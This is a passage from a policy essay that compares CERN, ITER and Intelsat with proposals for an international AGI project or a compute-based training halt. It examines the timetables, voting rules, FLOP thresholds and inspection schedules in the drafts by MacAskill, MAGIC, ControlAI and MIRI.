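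The engineering is also very difficult. ITER will be nearly ten times the size of the largest existing machine of its kind, and some of its enormous parts have to fit together to within a millimetre. The first Korean section took ten years to plan, prototype, make and test. Crews lowered it into place in May 2022, then found that its cooling pipes were prone to cracking and its edges were too misshapen to weld to the neighbouring sections. They lifted it out in July 2023. Federici and colleagues attribute the cracks to stress in the metal and traces of chlorine, and the misshapen edges to steel that shrank too much during welding.

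A single country could have made both mistakes. It might have caught them sooner with one manufacturer and one set of inspectors, but that's hard to know. ITER also attributes missing the 2016 schedule to the Covid-19 pandemic, poor quality control and optimistic planning, and doesn't say how many months of delay each cause added.

Most of the engineering trouble shouldn't affect a joint AI lab, because companies already build large data centres from parts they can buy in bulk. Disputes over sites and contracts are more likely to recur, since each member would want the buildings in its own country and the orders for its own firms. Members could avoid some of these disputes by contributing cash and letting the project buy what it needs.

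The table counts calendar months from the first public proposal, or for Euratom from the signing of the treaty that required the centre.

| Project and starting date | Interim body | Entry into force | First working machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN, December 1949 | 29 | 57 | 92 for the Synchrocyclotron; 119 for the Proton Synchrotron |
| Euratom's centre at Ispra, March 1957 | None for the centre | 10 for the treaty; 48 for the transfer of Ispra | 48 by World Nuclear News' date for the reactor's transfer; 72 by Sogin's |
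| ITER, November 1985 | 252 | 263 | About 580 to 590, if research starts in 2034 |

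## Intelsat and the proposal to copy it for AGI

Intelsat was the consortium that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Its members took a little over three years to sign their agreement, compared with 21 for ITER's partners, and its first satellite reached orbit eight months later. The members pooled a technology with obvious commercial value, which CERN's founders had avoided doing. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, has used Intelsat as the model for a draft treaty he calls "Intelsat for AGI".

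### A satellite already on order

In early 1961 the United States was behind in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. Two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked aides how the country could win. On 25 May he announced plans for both a Moon landing and a global satellite network, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The telephone company AT&T had told regulators the previous summer that it planned its own network. AT&T could probably have connected America and Europe sooner, but it had little commercial reason to serve poorer countries, which American officials wanted to reach to keep them from turning communist.

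The Communications Satellite Act of August 1962 assigned the satellite system to a new company, Comsat. It opened in February 1963 as a privately owned corporation with a mandate to build the system with other countries, according to COMSAT (1978). Communications carriers, AT&T's industry, got half of its shares and six of its 15 board seats, which gave them a stake in the network that displaced AT&T's plan. The US government hadn't consulted any foreign partners before committing itself, and it had no serious plan for how a joint system would work.

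| Date | Event | Months since Kennedy's speech |
|---|---|---|
| May 1961 | Kennedy commits the United States to a global system | 0 |
| August 1962 | Congress passes the Communications Satellite Act | 15 |
| August 1964 | Governments sign the interim agreements, which enter into force the same day | 39 |
| April 1965 | Intelsat launches its first satellite, Early Bird | 47 |
| By July 1969 | The network covers every inhabited continent | 92 to 98 |
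| August 1971 | The permanent agreements open for signature | 123 |
| February 1973 | The permanent agreements enter into force | 141 |

This is about twice as fast as CERN, which took 92 months to get from its first public proposal to its first accelerator. But Comsat had ordered Early Bird before any government signed, and it had raised $200 million by selling shares in June 1964. According to an American position paper from February 1964, published in the US State Department's collection of diplomatic records *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, Comsat was already due to start a limited North Atlantic service in 1965. The negotiators mainly wanted to bring in partners without delaying that schedule.

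The interim agreements allowed a launch within a year mostly because they did not delay work that had already begun. This was still an achievement, since many treaties would have delayed it. A joint AI project that hired an existing lab could start from a similar position, with a training run already under way during the negotiations.

### In force on the day of signature

The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), which is the legal text, shows how the negotiators saved time. To take effect, the agreement needed only two governments to sign without reserving the right to approve it later. A government that did need approval at home could declare that it was applying the agreement provisionally and then count as a full party. If it neither approved the agreement nor applied it provisionally within nine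 months, its signature lapsed and the others divided its share.

The Intelsat agreement entered into force on 20 August 1964, the day it opened for signature. Representatives from 15 countries signed it, and 11 of the signatures had legal effect, according to Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010). Those 11 included the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and West Germany. CERN's provisional agreement, which was quick by most standards, had taken 11 weeks to enter into force.

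It probably helped that Congress had already passed a law setting up Comsat and that Comsat had raised its own money, so the American government could sign without first asking for a large new budget. A government that wanted to start a joint AI project this way would need to pass the necessary domestic laws first.

The negotiating group was also small. Within a month of the 1962 act, American officials had decided to keep the UN and developing countries out of the talks, partly because they expected demands for one vote per country. Comsat wanted to deal with the European countries one at a time, but they refused and negotiated as a bloc. Forethought thinks that having a single European bloc sped up the negotiations.

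The Soviet Union was a harder case, because the United States had publicly promised a single global system. The Soviets accepted an American offer of talks in February 1964. In March Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, recommended holding them in June, because the European negotiations should by then have advanced far enough to make Soviet participation a small risk. MacAskill would treat China similarly, with allies agreeing on terms first and inviting it afterwards.

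Finally, the negotiators postponed deciding who would control the system in the long run, which was the most divisive question. The American position paper predicted that the Europeans might demand assurances about the permanent organisation in return for letting Comsat manage the interim one. It also noted that American bargaining power might be greatest in the early years, while the United States had a monopoly on the rockets and technology. Europe expected to catch up, so it had good reason to accept poor terms for a few years and renegotiate later.

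### Comsat as manager

Comsat managed the design, construction and operation of the satellites, following policies set by a committee of the larger investors. It bought the satellites from other companies by competitive tender. When bids were comparable in quality, price and timing, Comsat and the committee tried to spread the work among member countries in rough proportion to their investments. This gave national industries a chance at contracts without making Intelsat wait for each government to deliver its part, as ITER must.

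Each country's share of the committee's votes was based on its expected use of the satellites, which the negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. The United States started with about 60%, so it could carry an ordinary decision alone if enough other members attended the meeting. But on 14 subjects, including budgets, contracts, launches, the type of satellite and Comsat's fee, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5 percentage points. Decisions on these subjects therefore needed both the United States and some European support.

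Another rule protected the early launches from deadlock. If the committee hadn't agreed within 60 days on a budget, contract or launch needed for the first satellites, the margin fell to 8.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay a launch by two months but couldn't stop it. In practice, the committee made most of its decisions unanimously.

The financial terms would be harder to copy. Members shared an estimated cost of $200 million, roughly $2 billion in today's money, and no member had to contribute more if the cost rose. If it passed $300 million, they had to hold a special conference. Forethought's projected $1 trillion training run would cost 500 times Intelsat's original budget in today's money. Members could also leave with three months' notice, which would be a serious problem for an AI project if the departing state had the data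 centres.

### What the United States conceded later

The interim agreement set a timetable for its own replacement. The committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, the United States had to convene a conference within three months of the report, and the parties were to aim for new terms by 1 January 1970. The conference opened on time, in February 1969. Delegates then argued for more than two years, until a compromise proposed by Japan and Australia led to an agreed text in May 1971. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) opened for signature that August and entered into force in February 1973, about three years late.

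The delay suited the United States, which had tried to make the interim terms last as long as possible. Those terms had no expiry date and stayed in force until the new ones replaced them. They lasted eight and a half years.

The Americans gave up a good deal when the new terms arrived. They accepted a 40% cap on their vote, however much they used the satellites, and an assembly in which each country had one vote. Intelsat took over management from Comsat in a transition that lasted until 1979. Members also gained a procedure for setting up separate regional networks, which the interim agreements had ruled out.

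By then the network already covered the world. It used geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the Equator, because the American government had preferred them to the lower-orbiting type that AT&T was developing. The permanent agreements changed who ran the network but came too late to affect the choice of satellite. In 1965 the United States had also banned launches of non-Intelsat communications satellites from its territory, and Europe had no launcher of its own until 1979. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for over a decade.

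### Who would found an Intelsat for AGI

In MacAskill's proposal, campaigners in the United States first persuade their government to open talks. Meanwhile, a small group of other democracies forms a coalition, which gives them more bargaining power when they negotiate a deal with the United States. The members then invite all other countries to join.

The nine founders would be the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which Forethought considers essential to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan makes irreplaceable chips but wouldn't be a founder, because leaving it out might make China more willing to join. It could buy a stake later under the name "Chinese Taipei", perhaps at a discount in return for providing chip factories. MacAskill encourages China to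 join too, but assumes the United States would refuse to have it as a founder.

The allies would have more leverage than Europe had in 1964. They could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, close their markets to American AI or start a rival project, much as European countries built Airbus to compete with Boeing. The United States would gain partners to share the cost, a more secure supply of chips and access to foreign researchers. MacAskill admits that many of these threats look far-fetched now but expects countries to behave differently if they believe AGI is close. The allies' greater leverage might also slow the talks, since Intelsat's went quickly partly because Europe had so little.

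MacAskill thinks American leaders are more likely to agree to the project if they expect an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress in which AI improves AI. He also thinks they probably won't expect one. So if the project happens, it may well start late and in a hurry, which would make the use of existing labs and interim terms more important.

Ownership would determine the votes:

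| Owner | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing, including non-members that stop frontier training | 10%, half divided equally and half by population |
| Later investors, including companies | 23%, sold in stages to pay for successive training runs |

Companies could own shares but not vote. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could usually decide alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These would include which lab gets the contract, what limits to set on the values trained into the models, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights.

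The two-thirds rule might not stop the United States from passing decisions alone. The project would sell the last 23% of shares over time, so only 77% would have owners at the start. If only those shares count, the United States has 52 out of 77, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. Its share of the vote would be the same if companies, which can't vote, eventually bought all the remaining shares. The United States would need other countries' votes only if the total included unsold or non-voting shares, and the draft treaty doesn't settle whether it would.

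In MacAskill's summary of the plan, two-thirds of the founders would also have to agree to any major decision, which would fix the problem. With nine founders, that means six, so the United States would need at least five others. The draft treaty leaves this condition out, but it should be restored before anyone selects a contractor, since that choice may be the project's first major decision.

The draft also has no clause on entry into force, provisional application or withdrawal. Intelsat's clauses could fill the first two gaps. If two signatures were enough, the United States and Britain could start the project on the day they signed, and the ban on outside training would immediately cover the leading American labs. The withdrawal clause would need to be stricter than Intelsat's, which required only three months' notice.

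### Existing labs and larger training runs

Under the draft treaty, the project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI but would own the resulting models itself. It could later vote to transfer the intellectual property to a company.

Labs that didn't win a contract would face different restrictions depending on which part of the proposal became law. The summary bans all frontier training outside the project. A more detailed table bans only frontier training that serves AI research and development. The draft treaty is the loosest, allowing members to train above 10^27 FLOP only with approval and oversight. Companies wouldn't know what they were still allowed to do until members chose one of these versions.

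Unlike some other plans, MacAskill's doesn't involve buying up the losing labs. They could still train smaller models and buy shares in the project. He would invite any company worth more than $1 trillion to join. This is a bit like giving the telephone carriers half of Comsat, and it might soften the companies' opposition. But the carriers also got seats on Comsat's board, while companies in MacAskill's project would have no vote.

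The project would pay for training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times as large as they would otherwise be. A large lead would let it slow down at dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking it, and the extra compute would make companies want the contract. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner but thinks the added control, including the ability to stop and restart, is worth it.

A contract alone wouldn't provide enough compute for a run of that size, because a single lab is unlikely to have several times the compute of its own planned runs sitting idle. The project could combine chips from several labs, including any that became available once the ban took effect, or wait for new data centres. It might train a first model of ordinary size within months, but gaining the decisive lead would take longer.

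Under the draft, half of the compute would be in the United States and half in the territory of other founders, so that the Americans couldn't take it all. But if the project started on an American company's existing machines, probably much more than half would be in the United States until the foreign sites were ready. The draft has no rule for this transition. The allies would be least protected in the early months, although this may matter little if the first models are no more capable than the contractor's existing ones.

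### Permanent terms that arrive after AGI

MacAskill's treaty would be interim, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI and by 2045 at the latest. A related note, summarised in Forethought's series overview, argues that the first project to build AGI could turn into a world government without anyone planning it. If so, its founders shouldn't make their own rules permanent. Interim terms also let them start work before settling every question.

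The deadline for permanent terms is much later than it first appears. If AGI arrived in 2030, they would be due by 2035, and a delay as long as Intelsat's would push them to 2038. They are certain to precede AGI only if AGI arrives after 2045. Because MacAskill's definition of AGI is demanding, AI might automate most AI research well before the five-year period began.

Members would make nearly all of the project's major decisions during the interim period. They would choose the company, approve the limits on the model's values, deploy AGI and decide which countries were in good standing. They might also build superintelligence, which MacAskill thinks could follow AGI very soon. Intelsat's choice of satellite was much less consequential, because other countries could still build competing networks once they had the technology, whereas a country that fell behind in superintelligence might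 never catch up.

Bargaining power could also shift toward the United States. Europe accepted American control of Intelsat in 1964 because it expected to be stronger when the permanent talks began. If the United States became more dominant as AGI approached, its partners would have a weaker position in 2035 than in 2027. A promise to renegotiate would then be worth much less to them, and the United States might have little reason to offer concessions.

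The strongest argument for accepting this risk is that the alternative may be no agreement. Intelsat's negotiators took over two years to agree on far simpler permanent rules, so settling permanent rules for AGI first could easily take a decade. The allies might be better off with a weak say in an early project than with no project. They would also have some protection from the start if the rule requiring six of the nine founders to agree applied to all major decisions.

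A better schedule would open the permanent talks when the project begins and set a deadline tied to a capability that comes before AGI, such as automating most AI research. CERN's provisional agreement was set to lapse after 18 months unless members extended it, which gave every member some leverage. A similar rule here would be risky, because the ban on outside training would lapse too, and a state that thought it could win a race might let that happen. Members could avoid this by letting only the Americans' extra votes expire and keeping the ban in force.

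### A threshold above most current models

Labs usually keep their training compute secret, so anyone setting a threshold has to estimate how much a frontier model needs. In January 2026, 10^27 FLOP may have seemed close to the frontier. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, has since disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. According to backslashN (2026), in a post on the forum LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*), this figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first.

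So a member of MacAskill's project could use more than ten times as much compute as most of these models needed without needing approval. The treaty's oversight is supposed to prevent outside labs from automating AI research, but it applies only above the threshold, so a member could still train a model for that purpose below it.

The figure leaves out some important models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic has three models it hasn't released, the newest of which is considerably more capable than its best public model. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0, one of the company's larger models, might have needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP. MacAskill's "considerably larger" run would fall below the threshold if it were three times that size (9 × 10^26), but would exceed it at ten times (3 × 10^27). Nesov also guesses that Anthropic's next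 large model will use about 1.5 × 10^27, which the rule would cover.

Better algorithms will make any fixed threshold less useful. Nesov estimates that improvements in 2026 cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by about two-thirds, so a model as good as Fable 5.0 might now take only 10^26 FLOP. These are one commenter's guesses, but Anthropic also attributes much of the recent progress to algorithms. The project could lower MacAskill's threshold but would have to do so immediately, and the United States could block the change if it wanted to protect its own companies.

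Anthropic has recommended a threshold for regulating large developers that is a hundredth of MacAskill's. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that it had supported 10^26 as a starting point but had recommended 10^25 since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The two thresholds are not fully comparable, because a rule that makes companies report on their models can cover far more of them than a rule that stops training. But some draft treaties that restrict training also set thresholds below MacAskill's.

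McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much they speed up research. This would suit MacAskill's aim better than measuring compute alone, since he wants to restrict one particular ability. But inspectors can test a model only once it is at least partly trained. A workable rule might require approval for training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and regular tests during smaller runs at any lab with enough chips to exceed that threshold.

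### MacAskill's doubts and other people's

MacAskill says the proposal's details are almost certainly wrong and offers them for others to improve. He worries that an international project would be more bureaucratic than well-regulated companies and would concentrate power more. In the notes to the LessWrong version, Forethought acknowledges that the voting shares underrepresent most of the world's population. The United States might also refuse to let foreign leaders switch off its data centres. Each founder could instead own a fraction of the chips and be able to destroy only its own.

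One reader there objected that the plan would amount to a permanent world dictatorship by the Five Eyes, which could outvote everyone else. The reader gave those five countries 67% of the votes, but all nine founders share that 67%. The broader complaint is still fair, especially if the United States can reach two-thirds by itself. The reader also doubted that China, or a Europe increasingly wary of the United States, would accept such terms. A second reader asked what the plan had learned from the failure of the Baruch Plan, given that the United States and China were already racing. MacAskill's approach doesn't need a rival's consent at the start, but if China stayed outside, the project would need to keep its lead or persuade China to stop by offering access to models and a share of the profits.

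Another reader defended the plan against concerns about concentration of power, arguing that private development could also leave one company dominant, and that the heads of a few American companies might be more alike than the leaders of several countries. This is a reasonable point, but it depends on the other governments having real influence in important votes.

Security may be a bigger obstacle. A commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought a multinational project would find it hard or even impossible to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone could make the idea undesirable. Intelsat gave its members free access to its inventions and technical data. An AI project would have to share far less, perhaps only the use of its models, so its members would get less in return for joining.

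In early 1964 the Pentagon wanted to share Comsat's network, and Sweden and Austria reportedly said they couldn't join a system with half its capacity reserved for the American military. The Pentagon eventually built its own satellites. The members of an AI project couldn't separate military from civilian uses so easily, because the same model might write software for a bank and plan a cyberattack.

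MacAskill has become more hesitant about an international project since he first wrote the proposal. He now thinks it more likely that using AI to do AI research will speed up progress less dramatically, and that companies will make their models safe for ordinary commercial reasons. Forethought doesn't currently plan to continue the work, so someone else would have to fix the draft before governments could use it.

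## Plans that stop other development first

MacAskill would start a joint project and restrict everyone else's training at about the same time. Three other plans put the restriction first. Two of them, MAGIC and *A Narrow Path*, would also set up a shared lab. The third, a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes no lab for developing more capable AI. MIRI expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe.

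A joint lab would need to move quickly mainly because someone else might build superintelligence before it opens. If governments halted other development, the lab could take ten years to reach the frontier, as CERN did, without anyone else building superintelligence first. This is the main argument for halting first, and it depends on how quickly a halt could start and how long it would last.

### MAGIC

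*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to train AI above a set amount of compute. The paper calls for an immediate restriction on all other advanced AI development.

Member states would order cloud companies to block training runs above the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues think this would need no new domestic monitoring, because cloud companies already track how much computing their customers use. That works for a lab that rents its chips, but a company with its own data centres would have to enforce the limit on itself. In the longer term, members would keep a directory of AI chips and restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

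MAGIC would begin with the largest existing models, which in 2023 meant GPT-4, and look for safer designs with the same abilities. If it could prove these designs safe, it would slowly move on to more capable models. If not, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Its first products would probably be scientific tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, and all members would share the benefits. Because it would start with existing models, MAGIC could open without a record-breaking data centre, but it would need copies of the leading companies' models.

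Hausenloy and colleagues propose that the lab's scientists go through background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and that each see only part of the work. The scientists would sign secrecy agreements backed by the threat of prison, and promise not to work on similar projects after leaving. The lab would be in a neutral country, or it could be a network of fewer than ten labs, which would allow more varied research but be harder to secure. The lab's monopoly should help it recruit, since it could offer researchers work that would be illegal elsewhere.

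Hausenloy and colleagues are much vaguer about how to get there. They suggest that the United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced AI could start with national moratoriums, which could become the basis for a treaty creating MAGIC. They set aside whether this is politically feasible and what laws it would take. Their proposal has no timetable, interim body or terms for acquiring companies' clusters or models.

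Between the first national ban and MAGIC's opening, the leading labs would have stopped their main work, and these gaps would leave nobody responsible for hiring their researchers or securing their unfinished models. A provisional council like CERN's could do much of this at modest cost, but governments would need to set it up before the bans took effect.

### *A Narrow Path*

The campaign group ControlAI published a three-phase plan, *A Narrow Path*, in 2024. In Phase 0, countries immediately pass laws and create institutions to stop anyone from developing AI that people can't control. ControlAI expects these measures to prevent superintelligence for 20 years if governments carry them out correctly. Phase 1 adds international institutions so that the restrictions survive rivalry between states. Phase 2 uses the remaining time to develop a science of intelligence and ways to build AI that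 is safe by design.

The international institutions include a shared lab called GUARD. An online commenter on the plan saw its core idea as a variant of a Manhattan Project for AI, with a ban on competitors and more attention to international stability. The commenter suggested GUARD raise money as companies do, by selling shares and access to its models, which might win over the industry and shorten the dangerous period of racing. That might work, but having shareholders would also give the lab a reason to release models quickly, and a halt is supposed to remove that pressure.

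National measures come first. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, a follow-up campaign, lists policies that countries can adopt immediately. These policies would ban the deliberate development of superintelligence and prohibit certain abilities that could lead to it, such as automated AI research and hacking. Before running a model, a company would have to show that the model won't use the forbidden abilities. A ControlAI policy brief proposes requiring a licence for training above 10^25 FLOP. Applicants would have to submit a detailed plan for reducing the risks.

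The most contentious rule in *A Narrow Path* bans AI from improving other AI. One reader thought this would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. ControlAI replied that the rule covers only systems that developers find through mathematical optimisation, and exempts software written by hand. Another reader pointed out that this still covers ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system, since developers find a model's weights by optimisation. That seems right, so the exemption is much narrower than it sounds.

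Countries that act nationally don't have to wait for ratification, but one of them has to stop first and hope that others follow. The same problem arose in the 1946 dispute over atomic weapons.

### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has by far the most detailed timetable. It contains 15 draft articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. The halt could last for decades, and a joint lab would come at the end of it, if at all. Conditions for ending the halt might include the creation of a globally monitored AI development project and years of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend.

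The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. This is a thousandth of MacAskill's threshold and a hundredth of the 10^26 FLOP that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and could use only techniques on an approved list. The article clearly requires this approval, although the commentary says that these runs need only be reported. Smaller runs would be free of oversight. The draft also bans further training runs above 10^23 FLOP on existing models.

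A council, at first just the United States and China, would make decisions by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would coordinate inspections and update the limits, and either country could veto the body's decisions. Members could use sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes against any state that tried to build superintelligence, including states outside the agreement.

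The limits would be hard to enforce if inspectors didn't know where the chips were, so the draft would require anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity based on a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, from May 2026, compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university lab.

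An appendix sets out when authorities should have clusters of each size under monitoring:

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time the cluster needs to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The deadlines closely track the time each cluster would need to break the ban. An owner who started an illegal run on Day 1 with 1,000 or 100 chips would still be below the limit when inspectors arrived. Only the very largest clusters could pass it within hours, before an inspection.

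Article V instead gives each country 120 days from entry into force to find all its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. This is much stricter than the appendix's two years for small clusters, and probably unrealistic, since Scher and colleagues say that clusters below 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. It is also far too lenient for large clusters, because 1,000 chips could complete ten illegal runs in that time. The appendix's schedule is better for the big data centres and should be in the article.

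The draft also sets deadlines for running the agreement:

- Countries give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and update their chip registers at least every 90 days.
- After the council orders an inspection of a suspected site, the host country has 24 hours to let inspectors in. Each country faces at most 20 of these inspections a year.
- A country acknowledges another member's complaint within 36 hours and answers it within five days.
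- Emergency changes to the limits lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them.
- Members review the agreement three years after entry into force and every three years after that.
- A country that wants to leave gives 12 months' notice. During that time it gives up its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or makes them permanently unusable.

Several of these periods begin when the treaty enters into force, but no article specifies when that happens. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, every state that negotiated the treaty would have to consent first. This might be tolerable if only the United States and China negotiated, but each additional country could delay the start.

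The draft also has no interim secretariat, though an appendix asks governments to prepare by tracking large clusters, setting up secure sites and training personnel. American and Chinese agencies would do much of the inspecting, so they could probably cover the largest data centres without waiting for the Technical Body to hire anyone. But all training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, including harmless work, would have to stop until the Technical Body published its list of approved techniques.

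*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the opposite problem. It gives a new international agency 30 days to respond to a request to train an AI model in the middle range, and treats silence as approval. If the agency had no staff in its first month, it would approve every request by default.

The annotations to that text explain why this problem is harder for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could rely on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which was more than a decade old when the treaty took effect. AI has no equivalent agency, so a treaty would have to create its own inspectorate. The inspectors would have to be ready on the first day, since someone with a large data centre can break the ban within hours.

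### What would happen to one company

Suppose an American company has a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents, 1,000 researchers and a model halfway through a planned training run of 10^26 FLOP. At the optimistic speeds in MIRI's appendix, the data centre would need about six more days to finish training the model.

MIRI's draft agreement wouldn't stop the company from training until it entered into force. If ratification took several months, the company could finish this model and start on the next. Any company that expected the halt would have a strong reason to hurry, which could make the months before the agreement took effect unusually dangerous. The two governments could prevent this by applying the ban provisionally from the day they signed.

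**On Day 1**, American officials and international inspectors would arrive to make sure nobody removed chips, while aircraft or satellites monitored the site for suspicious activity. The main training run would have to stop at once, because the draft has no grace period. The company could keep running its older models for customers. Inspectors might limit the speed of the connections between chips, since large-scale training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. If the inspectors couldn't verify what the chips were doing, the company would have to switch them off.

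The company would keep its half-finished model, as no article requires anyone to delete or surrender weights. If the model counts as an AI that existed before the agreement, the company could, with the inspectors' approval, add up to 10^23 FLOP of training in one run, which would take the cluster about 17 minutes. If an unfinished model doesn't count as existing, the ordinary limit applies, and the model has already exceeded it many times over. The draft doesn't say whether separate runs on the same model count toward the same limit. They should, because otherwise the company could ask to finish its model in 500 separate runs.

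**By Day 10**, inspectors would have reached the company's other clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents. **By Day 100**, they would be monitoring those above 100 H100-equivalents, and authorities would be moving clusters of fewer than 1,000 into secured buildings, where the company could still use them remotely. **By Day 120**, the government would have to submit a register of the location, type and quantity of chips in every covered cluster, with serial numbers where available. The company would still own its chips but would have lost their most valuable use. The draft suggests subsidising electricity to encourage compliance, and governments could also buy the chips.

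The researchers would have to stop working on better training methods for general-purpose AI, but they could move to specialised fields such as medical diagnosis. American and Chinese officials could interview them, track where they worked and place auditors in their company. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development, so this monitoring may be feasible. They mention a programme that kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs, but none of the draft's articles provides money for a similar one.

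Under MAGIC, the first important date for a company training a frontier model would be the start of the American moratorium. If the company rented its chips, the cloud provider would block the training run. The company could use the cluster for smaller or specialised models, and it would keep the unfinished model unless a later treaty required it to hand the model over. Researchers who wanted to continue frontier work would have to wait for MAGIC to open and then pass its selection process, and many would probably find other jobs first.

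ControlAI's national policies would be less restrictive for the company in some respects. It would keep its cluster and staff, and could apply for a licence to finish the model. To run the model, it would have to show that the model won't use forbidden abilities, which would be difficult if customers wanted it for AI research. The rule against AI improving AI could be a bigger obstacle, because labs already use existing models to write code. In an emergency, the developer or its compute provider would have to shut the model down. A reader of *A Narrow Path* worried that both would hesitate because of the cost, and suggested giving the regulator control of the shutdown. The reader later realised that the plan probably intends something like this once suitable hardware exists.

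### How much time a halt would buy

How much time a halt gives governments depends first on who joins. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. These are rough estimates from 2025, but they make MAGIC's route through national moratoriums look difficult. Governments would have perhaps six months to bring China into a treaty, and the permanent agreements behind CERN, Intelsat and ITER all took longer than that just to go from signature to entry into force.

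A treaty with China from the start would avoid this, but it might take years to negotiate. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will didn't exist. They describe a gradual path that starts with a joint declaration and some information sharing, then adds secure communication channels, annual disclosures about important AI systems and advance notice of large training runs. The AI incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 is roughly one of these early steps. Neither government has publicly promised the disclosures or the advance notice. MIRI argues that political will often appears suddenly, for instance after a near miss. That's plausible, but such a sudden change would leave little time to train inspectors.

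Even a halt that every country obeyed would weaken as algorithms improved. If a frontier model takes *C* operations when the halt begins, the limit is *L*, and the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, then developers can lawfully match the old frontier after

*t* = log(*C*/*L*) / log(*r*) years.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that *r* has been about 3. With *C* at 10^26 FLOP and *L* at 10^24, that gives 4.2 years, about as long as Intelsat needed to launch its first satellite but little more than half the time CERN needed to start its first accelerator. After 8.4 years, developers could match the old frontier below 10^22 FLOP, where nobody would monitor them. If algorithms improved sixfold each year, these periods would shrink to 2.6 and 5.1 years.

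Progress could also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most modern language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, which equals nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Scher and colleagues also worry that entirely different approaches to AI might need much less compute from the start.

Repeatedly lowering the limit would work for a few years. MAGIC would do this, and so would the international agency in Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, though that agency could also raise the limit if that became safe. But over the 20 years in *A Narrow Path*, a threefold yearly improvement would compound to a factor of about 3.5 billion. To hold abilities constant, a limit of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to about 3 × 10^15 FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in around three seconds. The trend surely can't continue for that long, but the limit would reach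 ordinary computers well before the 20 years were up.

This is why MIRI's draft also bans research into better training methods. Large companies pay for much of this research and test ideas on big clusters, so banning both the research and the clusters would probably slow progress considerably. If *r* fell to 1.5, the first period would last about 11 years instead of four. The research ban would be much harder to enforce against small groups, and Scher and colleagues admit that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and commonly available hardware.

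Existing AI models could make the research ban harder to enforce too. The draft lets companies keep running them, and a capable enough model could look for better algorithms without any new training. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models weren't obviously good enough to speed up progress much this way. They also warned that monitoring would become harder the longer capabilities advanced before an agreement, so a halt that started later would probably gain less time.

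The first few years of a halt might be the most useful for a joint lab. Inspectors would have a register of all the large clusters, and companies would have training capacity they couldn't use, so the lab could rent some of it within months instead of building its own data centres. Waiting a decade could give the lab more time but a slower start, because many of the chips would have worn out, the draft would have blocked research into better ones, and many of the researchers would be out of practice.

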